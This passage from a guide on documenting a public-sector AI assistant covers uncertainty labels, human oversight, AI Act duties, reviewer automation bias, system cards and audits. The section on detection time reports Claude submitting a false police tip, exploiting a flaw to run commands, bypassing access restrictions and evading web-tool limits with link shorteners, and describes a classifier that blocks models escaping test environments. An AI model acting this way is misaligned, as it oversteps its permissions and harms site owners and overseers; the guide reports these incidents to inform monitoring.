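Numbers aren't necessarily clearer. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked its answer.

They also ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults, each of whom saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, maths or medication. On average, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. After they learned whether the answer was correct, the type of confidence or source label no longer affected their trust. Trust fell most when an answer labelled as high-confidence turned out to be wrong. The effects might be larger in real use, because these participants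 had no decision to make.

More detailed uncertainty signals can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting errors. Showing it for larger units ("relations") made them less likely to click on links or search the web. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which highlighting uncertain parts reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

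*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes another limit. In earlier research, confidence scores made people's trust more realistic but didn't improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell which answers with the same score were right. A resident who sees "70%" can't tell whether her answer is one of the 60 right ones in that bin or one of the 40 wrong ones. For a question about repaying benefits, it is better to send her to a caseworker than to show her the number.

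### "AI can make mistakes"

Many chatbots show the same short notice under every answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of notice with detailed cards about the risks of language models. After seeing one or the other, 500 US adults rated how much they trusted these models for health information. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the notice and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks reduced trust more than general ones, while explanations of how the models work made no clear difference.

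The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a language model. People rated this confidence 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 with the notice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues had no group without a notice, so their results don't show whether the notice has any effect. They also didn't measure whether people made better decisions. But the results suggest that even a detailed warning about AI in general mostly lowers trust indiscriminately.

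Of the housing assistant's 1,000 test answers, 120 were wrong. A notice under every answer can't help anyone find them. A caveat on only the 150 answers with a confidence below 80% would help, because 70 of those were wrong (47%), compared with 50 of the other 850 (6%). However, residents might assume that an answer without a caveat must be correct, so the office should also keep a short general notice.

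A specific message can also help the resident decide what to do next:

| Situation | Blanket notice | Specific message |
|---|---|---|
| The income limit is due for review | "AI can make mistakes." | "This limit took effect on 1 July 2025. The office reviews it every July, so check the linked page before you apply." |
| Two documents disagree | "AI can make mistakes." | "Our documents give different deadlines. A caseworker can confirm which one applies to you." |
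| The question is ambiguous | "AI can make mistakes." | "Do you mean your daughter's wages or her student grant?" |

The office should try these messages on about 20 residents and ask each what they would do next. If several think the first message means the limit has already changed, the office should rewrite it.

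## Describing human oversight

Most of the housing assistant's rules for blocked and uncertain questions refer the question to a caseworker. These rules work only if the caseworker has time for the question, can see the information the assistant had and has the authority to give a different answer. The use statement mentions caseworkers but none of these conditions, so a buyer can't tell how many caseworkers the assistant needs.

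Organisations often document human oversight badly. According to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, teams that have to show who oversees their AI tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform, distinguishes a record of approval from evidence of what the approver saw. In its example, a clinician overrides a confident AI recommendation, and six months later the organisation may be unable to show which confidence score was on the screen or which model version produced it.

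### Five forms of oversight

The entries for the housing office are invented. The fourth row assumes a future release that can fill in and send the income reporting form for a resident.

| Form | Who does it, with what training and authority | What they see, and the time they have | What triggers it | After an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Head of the benefits team, who knows the rules and can reject any page | A draft page of the public guide beside the policies it cites; 30 minutes | Every new or changed page | The page goes back to its writer with reasons |
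| Review of samples | A senior caseworker, trained on past errors, who can order a correction | The full response record; four minutes | 100 random answers a week | The office corrects the fault and searches for other answers that have it |
| Escalated cases | Caseworkers with two days' training, who can give any answer the rules allow | The question, the passages and the reason for the handover; four minutes | A block or an abstention | The resident gets the caseworker's answer, and the record stores the reason |
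| Approval of an agent's action | The resident, who needs no training and can refuse | The completed form, with the agent's entries highlighted; no time limit | Every attempt to send a form | The form stays unsent and the resident can edit it |
| Power to stop the system | The duty manager, who practises twice a year and needs nobody's permission | Alerts, error counts and complaints; 15 minutes to decide | An alert, or a call from any caseworker | The chat page shows a phone number, and only the head of the team can restart the assistant |

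Review before release is the only form of human oversight in which a person checks every output before it reaches a reader. Reviewing all 20,000 monthly answers at four minutes each would take 1,333 hours a month, so the office uses this form only for the guide.

The column on authority needs to include both the reviewer's job title and any approval they need before contradicting the assistant. If a caseworker has to ask a supervisor before contradicting the assistant but not before agreeing with it, the office has made it easier to agree.

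An approval step is useful only if the screen shows the user what she is approving. In its help pages, Anthropic advises people who use Claude in their browser to review proposed actions before approving them, especially on unfamiliar websites. A resident can do that if she sees the completed form, but not if she sees only "Continue?" Asking her at every click would teach her to approve without reading, so the office asks only before a form leaves her computer.

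Some actions happen too fast for a person to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches the company's models during tests. If a model aggressively probes the test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Documentation of such a system should cover both the software's initial decision and the human's decision that follows.

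### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's rule on oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

The people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

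- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law in areas such as policing or border control.

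The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to believe the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. They must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or supports decisions about them.

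Neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum workload or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A provider could therefore specify "review by a trained caseworker" after testing with reviewers who had ten minutes per case, and a deployer could follow that instruction with reviewers who have only one minute. The instructions for use should state the time per case and workload used in the provider's tests.

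According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 14 takes effect on the same dates as the other rules for high-risk systems. The housing assistant is probably not high-risk, but the five abilities in Article 14 still make a useful checklist for the office.

### Ninety-five seconds per case

With the filter at 0.70 and the abstention threshold at 80%, caseworkers receive the 948 blocked questions and 15% of the other 19,052, or about 3,806 cases a month (all figures for the office are invented). Handling these cases at four minutes each takes 254 hours a month.

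Suppose the office has 100 staff hours a month for these cases. If caseworkers try to finish every case, each gets about 95 seconds. That may be enough to read the question and one passage, but hardly enough to check whether an exception applies. If they spend four minutes on each, they finish 1,500 cases and the queue grows by about 2,300 a month. The assistant's documentation might truthfully include the statement "a trained caseworker handles every uncertain question", although most residents in the queue would never get a proper answer.

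The office can reduce the load by changing the thresholds:

| Setting | Cases for caseworkers | Hours needed | Answered directly | Wrong answers among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 0.70, abstain below 80% | 3,806 | 254 | 16,194 | about 950 |
| Filter 0.90, abstain below 80% | 3,321 | 221 | 16,679 | about 980 |
| Filter 0.70, abstain below 60% | 1,901 | 127 | 18,099 | about 1,710 |
| Filter 0.90, abstain below 60% | 1,359 | 91 | 18,641 | about 1,770 |

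Only the settings in the last row fit into 100 hours, and they almost double the number of wrong answers that go straight to residents. They also let 120 requests for an eligibility decision past the filter each month instead of 40. Someone under pressure to clear the queue could make both changes in a few minutes, and every measure of the caseworkers' performance would improve. The record should therefore show the thresholds and staff hours together, and name a person who must approve a change to either.

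Monthly averages also hide busy days. After the office announces a new income limit, a week's worth of questions may arrive in one morning. The record should therefore give the longest wait as well as the average.

### The errors that no caseworker sees

In the first row of the table, the assistant answers 16,194 questions directly. In the test, 50 of its 850 answers were wrong, and at that rate about 950 of the 16,194 would be wrong. All 16,194 answers passed every filter and had a confidence of at least 80%, so none of them go to a caseworker, and adding staff to the queue wouldn't help catch the errors.

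The weekly samples would find only a few of the wrong answers. About 400 random answers a month would contain around 24 errors. That is enough to estimate the error rate, probably as between 4% and 9%, but the samples would miss more than 900 other wrong answers that residents received. Finding half of all the errors by random review would mean checking about 8,100 answers, which would take 540 hours. The sample of 400 takes 27 hours. If those come out of the same 100 hours, the time for each escalated case drops from 95 seconds to 69.

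The office would have to learn of the remaining errors through complaints, which is unlikely. If 5% of the residents who get a wrong answer outside the sample complain, the office learns of about 46 errors in addition to the 24 in the sample, for a total of 70 out of 950. About nine in ten of these residents would have to complain to bring the number of undiscovered errors below 100 a month. But a resident who wrongly believes that she need not report her daughter's wages has no reason to complain until the office asks for its money back.

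To improve on this, the office can put a button for reporting doubtful answers next to the response reference, so that a complaint leads straight to the record. It can also choose some answers for review because errors in them would be serious. If 2,000 of the direct answers concern deadlines and repayments and 12% of those are wrong, 200 of them would contain about 24 errors, the same number as 400 answers chosen at random. The office also needs a random sample, because it can't estimate the overall error rate from answers chosen for their risk.

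One wrong answer can also help reviewers find many others. If the reviewer finds that the assistant used the old income rule, the office can search the response records for every answer generated with the same passage. A sample of 400 is therefore far more useful for finding repeated faults than for finding unrelated mistakes.

### Whether reviewers notice errors

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise an error when it is on the screen, but research on automation bias gives reasons to doubt this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, summarises the research on people and distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the software didn't flag. A caseworker who passes on the assistant's wrong deadline makes an error of commission, while a reviewer who reads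 only the sentences that the groundedness check has highlighted risks an error of omission.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that gives an idea of the size of the effect. The researchers gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included judging its output critically. Half could see ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. The doctors' average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice. The trial was small and had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. But the training clearly didn't fully protect them from bad advice, and the housing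 office's caseworkers get only two days of training.

Looking things up doesn't necessarily help people judge an AI system's answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from a system they knew was usually, but not always, right. None of the forms of help tested gave an overall advantage. In one study, arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the system was wrong. In the other, people did research online and became more confident in the system's answers, including the incorrect ones.

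The design of the review form also affects how well reviewers catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an annotation task. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and this made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. The office could let its reviewer flag a doubtful answer with one click and correct it later.

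Some measures reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* lists research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations also helped when they made checking the output easier than doing the task alone, but in other experiments they made over-reliance worse. For the office, a link to the exact sentence in the income rule is therefore probably better than a paragraph on why the assistant chose it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people like interfaces that make them decide first less than ones that demand little effort. Deciding first also takes time, which a caseworker with 95 seconds doesn't have.

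Reviewers under pressure may take shortcuts. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) relays a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. If the housing office's reviewer pastes answers into another chatbot, the record will show a human review even though it was largely a second automatic check, possibly prone to the same errors. The rules for reviewers should state which tools they may use.

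The office shouldn't measure its reviewers by how often their verdicts are right. Since about 94% of the direct answers are correct, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it would be right 94% of the time. The share of wrong answers that the reviewer catches is much more informative:

catch rate = (wrong answers the reviewer flags) / (all wrong answers the reviewer sees)

The integrator can measure what share of errors the reviewer catches by adding answers with known errors to the sample, after telling the reviewer that it sometimes does so. No resident ever receives these answers. Suppose the reviewer flags 26 of 40 planted errors over three months. The catch rate is 65%, with a plausible range of 50% to 78%. If the reviewer also finds 16 real errors in a month's sample of 400, the true number is probably closer to 16/0.65, or about 25. Without the planted errors, the office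 would have reported an error rate of 4% when it was really about 6%.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. An outdated income limit that is €50 too low is a much better test than a limit of €9 million, which anyone can spot.

### Green's objection and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies that require people to supervise government algorithms and argues that such policies can do harm. The evidence suggests that people can't do what most of these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the result worse. Green argues that the policies still make the systems look safe. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, and when something goes wrong, that person gets the blame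 instead of the agency or the vendor.

For example, a council member might ask the housing office whether the assistant makes mistakes, and the office might reply that trained caseworkers are in the loop. Caseworkers are involved in 3,806 cases a month, but all of the roughly 950 wrong answers are in the other cases.

Green would shift the burden to the institution by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before it adopts the system. The public would then be able to review that justification and approve or reject it.

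Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They set out four conditions under which a person can oversee a system effectively, which the housing office could apply as follows:

| Condition | What it means for the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| Enough power over the system and its effects | They can correct an answer before the resident acts on it |
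| Suitable access to information | They see the passages, the versions and the reason for the handover |
| Self-control | They aren't too tired or rushed to act on their own judgement |
| Fitting intentions | They want to find errors, and their targets don't reward them for clearing the queue |

The caseworkers do well on the second condition and badly on the third. They also fail the first for answers that go directly to residents, because they never see those answers and so cannot influence them.

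Listing conditions for human oversight doesn't show that meeting them makes oversight work. Better evidence that it can work comes from experiments in which a change to the task, such as having people decide before seeing the system's answer, reduced over-reliance. These experiments mostly used short tasks with volunteers, and it's less clear how long the gains last for someone who reviews answers every day.

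Both positions accept oversight that has evidence behind it. They differ mainly on what to expect from an untested arrangement, and the trials with doctors and annotators seem to justify Green's pessimism. So until the housing office has measured what share of the assistant's errors caseworkers catch, it shouldn't accept a higher error rate on the grounds that a caseworker will check the answers.

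### How long it takes to notice a problem

Even a reviewer with a high catch rate may find an error too late. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

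The police did not hear about it until 81 days later, when Anthropic notified them on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* confirms the date.

Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal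 evaluations.

An approval step before each form could have prevented the false tip. Without one, finding the error depends on how quickly someone reads the logs. An 81-day gap can mean that nobody looked for 80 days, or that somebody found the tip in the first week and the company spent the rest of the time investigating and reporting it. Late detection calls for better monitoring and late notification for a faster decision about whom to tell, so a record needs separate dates for each.

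A search can also miss problems because it doesn't cover all the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The scan found three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, the company found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Similarly, if the housing office took its weekly sample only from the English chat page, a fault in the Spanish answers could last for months.

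The office can estimate its detection time in advance. If a fault affects a share *f* of all direct answers and the reviewer checks *n* random answers a week, then

chance of catching it in a given week = 1 − (1 − *f* × catch rate)^*n*

Suppose an outdated rule makes 81 answers a month wrong, or 0.5% of the total. If a reviewer checks 100 answers a week and recognizes every error, each weekly review has a 39% chance of finding at least one of these wrong answers, and the office needs about two and a half reviews on average to notice the problem. If the reviewer recognizes only 65% of errors, the chance falls to 28% and the average rises to about three and a half reviews. By then, around 65 residents would have received the wrong answer.

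An entry in the office's incident log could look like this (all invented):

| Event | Date | Days since the fault began |
|---|---|---|
| The new income rule takes effect, but the old one stays in the index | 1 July | 0 |
| The reviewer notices an answer based on the old rule | 24 July | 23 |
| The duty manager stops answers about income | 24 July | 23 |
| The office identifies 62 affected answers from the response records | 27 July | 26 |
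| The office warns residents | 29 July | 28 |

The log should also show whether a sample, a complaint or an alert led to the discovery. If complaints usually come first, the samples are too small or the reviewer is missing too much. Because the assistant has no logins, the office can reach most of the 62 residents only through a notice on its website. They have to report income changes within 30 days, so a warning on day 28 leaves the first of them two days to do so.

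## Keeping the documentation current as the system changes

The outdated income rule described in the incident log caused wrong answers for more than three weeks, while the assistant's release number stayed the same. Many parts that affect an answer can change between releases, sometimes without anyone at the office doing anything. Documentation that the integrator updates only with each release will be wrong for some of the time in between.

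### Five changes that need no new release

| Change | Entries to revise | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Model version, every result measured with the old model, confidence thresholds | All of them, including calibration and citations |
| Someone edits the system prompt | Prompt version and text; the use statement if the permitted tasks change | Requests for an eligibility decision, harmless questions it might now refuse, a sample of ordinary questions |
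| Staff re-index the collection | Inventory, index date, recall figures | Recall at five by topic, outdated documents in the top five, the same questions before and after |
| Someone moves a threshold | The threshold, the error rates on both sides of it, the caseworkers' workload | Misses and false alarms for a filter; coverage and accuracy for abstention |
| The integrator adds a tool | Permitted actions, accounts and permissions, approval steps, the use statement | Attempts to misuse the tool, the approval step, the stop procedure |

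A model update takes the most work because nearly every result depends on the model. Suppose the assistant still abstains below 80% confidence, but the updated model gives higher confidence scores (all figures for the office are invented). It now answers 930 of the 1,000 test questions instead of 850, and 85 of those answers are wrong instead of 50. The share of wrong answers has risen from 5.9% to 9.1%, although the threshold is the same. An office that relies on a hosted model should ask for a dated version that stays fixed, and for notice before the supplier withdraws it.

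Moving a threshold is the easiest change to document. If the integrator kept the scores from the last test, it can recalculate the error rates without running the model again. Adding a tool needs more thought. A tool that lets the assistant look up a resident's application, for example, could move the assistant into the EU's high-risk category.

Until someone reruns a test, the old result should stay in the documentation with a label such as "measured before the model update of 3 December". If the integrator changes only the version number at the top of the card, readers will assume that the 540 correct answers out of 600 came from the new model.

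### The hazard-aware system card

One housing office can keep track of these changes by hand, but a company with dozens of AI products will struggle. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, all at the open-source software company Red Hat, want software to do much of the work. Their hazard-aware system card has five main parts:

- The system blueprint covers the architecture, the data flows, the models and where they came from, and the system's intent and scope.
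- The hazard log lists possible harms that the developer found before launch, for instance by deliberately trying to make the system fail. Each has an estimate of how likely it is to occur for a given input.
- The section on embedded guardrails describes the safeguard against each hazard.
- The list of fixed issues identifies security flaws by their CVE numbers, from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and safety flaws by a new "AI Safety Hazard" number such as ASH-2025-0023.
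- The version history shows what changed in each release and which hazards it concerned.

No central body issues ASH numbers, so each company would assign its own. Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit that this could produce overlapping numbers and confusion about which products a hazard affects.

The card is a machine-readable file that follows a JSON schema, a formal description of the fields it must contain. While building a release, software fills in the fields from existing sources, such as the model registry, the guardrail settings and the issue tracker. It then validates the file against the schema, signs it and turns it into a web page for human readers. The company can produce a full version for its staff and a shorter one for the public.

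Other software can read the same file and block a release that fails a check. The proposed checks would fail if the card has no security contact, a hazard has no mitigation status, or the guardrails have gone back to an older version.

### The health assistant scenario

Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate the card with a hypothetical public chatbot, "AI Health Assistant", whose card is at version 1.2. After a sudden rise in user complaints, a review finds that people can get plausible but dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The safety team identifies this as a new variant of a known hazard and numbers it ASH-2025-0142.

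Engineers make a separate safety-check model more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions. They also add an instruction to the chatbot's system prompt to defer to a medical professional when wellness trends come up. Version 1.3 of the card, dated 23 July 2025, adds the hazard to the log and updates the descriptions of the guardrail and the system prompt.

The example is useful because one fix leads to changes in three parts of the card. But the changelog entry contains no test results, so a reader can't tell how many of the celebrity questions still get through, or how many harmless questions the more sensitive guardrail now blocks. The entry also omits the date the problem began, and its link to the incident report works only inside the company.

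The entry for version 1.2 is also weak. According to the entry, the engineers "adjusted model parameters" to make the chatbot faster, and this affected no safety components. Such an adjustment can change the model's answers even if every guardrail stays the same, so the claim about safety needs a test to support it. The history also has an entry for version 1.0 but none for 1.1.

### What automation and release checks can catch

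Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that automation keeps cards "current by construction", but this is true only of changes that go through the build process. A supplier's model update doesn't trigger a build at the housing office's integrator, and re-indexing the collection or changing a threshold in an admin panel may not either. To catch these changes, the integrator would need a scheduled job that compares the live settings with the card. Sidhpurwala and colleagues leave real-time card updates to future work.

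The proposed release checks test whether an entry exists or a version number has gone down. They don't test whether anyone reads mail sent to the security contact, or whether version 1.5 of a filter misses more than version 1.4. They also wouldn't have stopped version 1.2 of the health assistant, because nobody had yet discovered the celebrity variant. A check on test results would be stronger. For example, the office's integrator could block any release in which the eligibility classifier misses more than 10% of 300 test requests.

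Signing has a similar limit. A valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that its contents are true.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues built a proof of concept in which a script combines data from each stage of the build with a template. They don't report how much work this saved or how many errors the cards contained. They accept that people will have to write some of the content.

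Red Hat published its first system card for Ask Red Hat, a chatbot for its customers. By June 2026, it listed seven cards, all for its own products, and called them an "at-a-glance companion" to its security documentation. On that list, Red Hat promises links to safety fixes where applicable but doesn't mention hazard logs or ASH numbers. Red Hat has therefore adopted system cards, but it is less clear that it uses the full hazard-aware format, and no other company appears to have adopted that format.

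### What AI bills of materials list

The system blueprint is supposed to link to an AI bill of materials, which extends a software bill of materials (SBOM) to include models and datasets. An SBOM is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a common library, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its products contain that library.

The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX 3.0 is still in draft as an international standard (ISO, 2026), while Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) already covers CycloneDX 1.7.

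Governments have started to recommend what these lists should contain. In July, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners in other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which covers software in general. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian partner, notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had proposed such elements in May. Its voluntary list has 50 entries in seven groups: the bill itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators. For each model, the list includes the version, producer, licence, known limitations and a hash. But an author without access to the model's files should enter "unknown" for the hash. With a hosted commercial model, the housing office would therefore have no hash to reveal an unannounced update.

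### What a bill of materials cannot express

The G7 list covers a system's purpose only under "intended application area", with examples such as finance, healthcare and real-time use. An entry of "housing" would fit both an assistant that explains housing rules and one that decides who gets a flat. The working group considered a separate entry for how much autonomy a system has but decided against it, partly because countries may handle this differently, including through safety requirements.

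The list has no separate entry for system prompts and none for human oversight. The 1,200 policy documents could appear as a database among the system's components, but the dataset entries are for data used to develop and test models. The performance indicators cover security and operations, such as uptime and response time, so an assistant could score well on them while giving mostly wrong answers.

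The formats have some fields for describing purpose, mostly as free text. SPDX 3.0 has optional text fields for a model's limitations and for information about its application, so a file can be valid with both empty. SPDX also has a field for safety risk, but according to SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* page, its categories come from EU product safety rules and differ from those of the AI Act. A "high" rating in this field therefore doesn't mean that a system is high-risk under the Act.

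OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (2026) describes fields for users, use cases, technical limitations and ethical considerations. These fields belong to the model, not to the system that uses it.

The guide also shows how a structured record can contain nonsense. In its example for a made-up model, training uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours, about enough to boil four litres of water, and emits 31.22 tonnes of carbon dioxide. These numbers are meant only to illustrate the format, but a check for just a number and a unit in each field would also accept them in a real record.

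CycloneDX 2.0 should fill some of these gaps. OWASP CycloneDX announced it for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. It would record what an agent may do, which tools it may call, where it needs human approval, and what it actually does. Each claim would include its evidence and the name of whoever made it. For the housing office, the file could show that a caseworker must approve an action, but the office would still need measurements of the caseworkers' work to tell whether 95 seconds is enough for a proper check.

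### Cards drafted by language models

Language models could write the parts of the documentation that other software can't copy from a database. Two 2026 studies with the same lead author tested this for model cards and for data cards, which document datasets.

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from 2025 to fill in a card from the text of a research paper. They compared the results with 2,541 reference cards based on the paper, the code repository and the page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Language models had also written the reference cards, and two PhD students rated a sample of 100. The scores therefore measure agreement with carefully edited machine drafts, which may contain errors.

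The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, left out 21% of the fields in the reference model cards and 30% of those in the data cards. Three other language models rated the accuracy of what it did write at an average of 4.51 out of 5 for model cards and 4.31 for data cards. A card can be rated highly and still be incomplete, as GPT-5-Mini's model cards scored 4.28 for overall quality but covered only 22% of the reference fields.

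Averaged over all ten models, the cards covered more than 70% of the reference fields for model details and performance metrics, but less than half for ethical considerations and maintenance. Papers often contain little about those last two subjects. While building the reference cards, Zhang and colleagues compared drafts by three models and found that the ethics sections were among the most similar, mostly because the models had all written similar filler. An office that asked three models to draft the same entry could easily mistake this kind of similarity for evidence that the entry is correct.

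Giving the best model all three sources made almost no difference to the two students' ratings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model struggles to find scattered information in long documents. That is plausible, but the test measured text quality, not how many fields were filled, so it doesn't settle why fields were missing.

*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 human-annotated cards, half for models and half for datasets. Its system searches a paper repeatedly, rewording the query until a field seems complete. If a field stays empty, the system can fill it from the cards of similar models or datasets.

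Language models and human raters disagreed about whether the system's data cards were better than human-written ones. Two language models gave the system's data cards 4.47 and 4.48 out of 5, and both gave the human-written ones 4.31. Two groups of master's students, who rated 50 cards of each type, gave the human-written data cards higher scores, 3.59 and 3.70, compared with 3.34 and 2.74 for the system's. They also rated the human-written model cards slightly higher.

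The step that fills empty fields is risky for system documentation. Zhang and colleagues let it infer intended use and limitations from similar cards, but never names or contact details. A housing office has to decide the intended use of its own assistant, and copying that field from another city could permit uses that nobody at the office has approved. An empty field at least shows that somebody still has to decide.

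Neither study tested documentation of a complete system with private settings and staff. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe the cards in the first study as preliminary drafts that need human oversight.

### Which fields need a responsible person

For the housing assistant, the work could be divided like this:

| How to produce the entry | Fields | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Export it from the live system | Versions, thresholds, index date, document list, test counts | Checks that the export covers everything in use |
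| Let a language model draft it from named records | Summary of a change, description of the components, weaknesses found in tests | Compares each statement with its record and signs the entry |
| Have a named person write it | Intended and forbidden uses, acceptable error rates, authority and time for oversight, the decision to release | Makes the decision and gives the reason |

A language model is not useful for the first row, because software can copy those figures exactly and a model could only introduce errors. For the second row, the office should tell the model to leave a field empty when the records have no information on it.

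### A changelog entry for the housing assistant

Suppose the office shortens the deadline for reporting a change in income from 30 days to 14. Its entry might look like this (all invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Income rule, version 8, replaces version 7. Residents now have 14 days to report a change in income, not 30. |
| In force and searchable | 1 December 2026; searchable from 06:10 that day |
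| System | Release 3.2, unchanged; new index of 1 December |
| Old version | Removed from the index and all caches at 06:10; kept in the archive for appeals |
| Entries revised | Inventory, sample answer in the use statement, expected answers in the deadline test, list of guardrails |
| Search test | Version 8 in the top five for 58 of 60 questions about income reporting; version 7 for none |
| Answer test | "14 days" in 25 of 25 English answers and 21 of 25 Spanish ones |
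| Known problem | The other four Spanish answers gave 30 days, because the Spanish handbook still contains the old deadline |
| Temporary measure | Spanish questions about deadlines go to a caseworker until the handbook is corrected; about 40 extra cases a month |
| Tests not rerun | Calibration and the eligibility filter, because the model, the system prompt and the thresholds are the same |
| Approved by | Head of the benefits team, 1 December, 11:30 |

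Teams can easily forget to update the expected answers in the deadline test. If these still contained "30 days", the test would mark the four outdated Spanish answers as correct and the other 46 as wrong.

Software can supply the times, versions and counts in this entry, and a language model could draft the description of the change. The head of the benefits team has to decide whether the assistant may keep answering in English while the Spanish handbook is wrong, and whether the caseworkers can take on 40 more cases.

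## Checking the documentation against the system

The head of the benefits team approved the changelog entry of 1 December. The approval shows who is responsible for the entry, but not whether it is true. To find out, someone has to compare the documentation with the running system, preferably someone who works for neither the integrator nor the team that runs the assistant. In this example, the reviewer comes from the city's audit department, and her findings are hypothetical.

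### Listing the claims

The reviewer starts by splitting the documentation into separate claims. "It answers in English and Spanish, using the office's 1,200 policy documents" contains at least three, one about each language and one about the number of documents. It may also mean that the assistant uses only these documents. That would be a much stronger claim, so the reviewer should ask the office whether it meant that.

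For each claim, she writes down what would show it to be false and who has the evidence:

| Claim | What would contradict it | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The index contains 1,200 documents | A different number | Export from the live index |
| The eligibility filter blocks requests that score above 0.70 | A different live setting, or a request that scored 0.75 and got through | Settings and response records |
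| Caseworkers have four minutes per case | Shorter times | Response records and interviews |
| The model's supplier does not train on residents' questions | Residents' questions in the training data | Only the supplier has it |
| The assistant gives residents useful information | Nothing in particular | Nowhere |

The reviewer can't test either of the last two claims. The claim about training data is specific and may well be true, so the office could ask the supplier for an independent audit report. The claim about useful information needs rewriting before anyone can test it.

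A reviewer who only checks a list of claims won't find what the documentation leaves out. If the documentation gives no error rate for Spanish, the reviewer has no figure to test, and the office could pass the rest of the review. The reviewer should therefore also check that the documentation contains at least one testable claim about each of the five things the office has to document: intended use, retrieval, guardrails, uncertainty and oversight.

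### Drawing a sample of response records

The reviewer should choose the records at random herself, because the office might pick its tidiest ones. She should also check that the log is complete. If the web server counted 20,600 questions in a month and the log has only 20,000 records, the missing 600 may be the ones that crashed the software.

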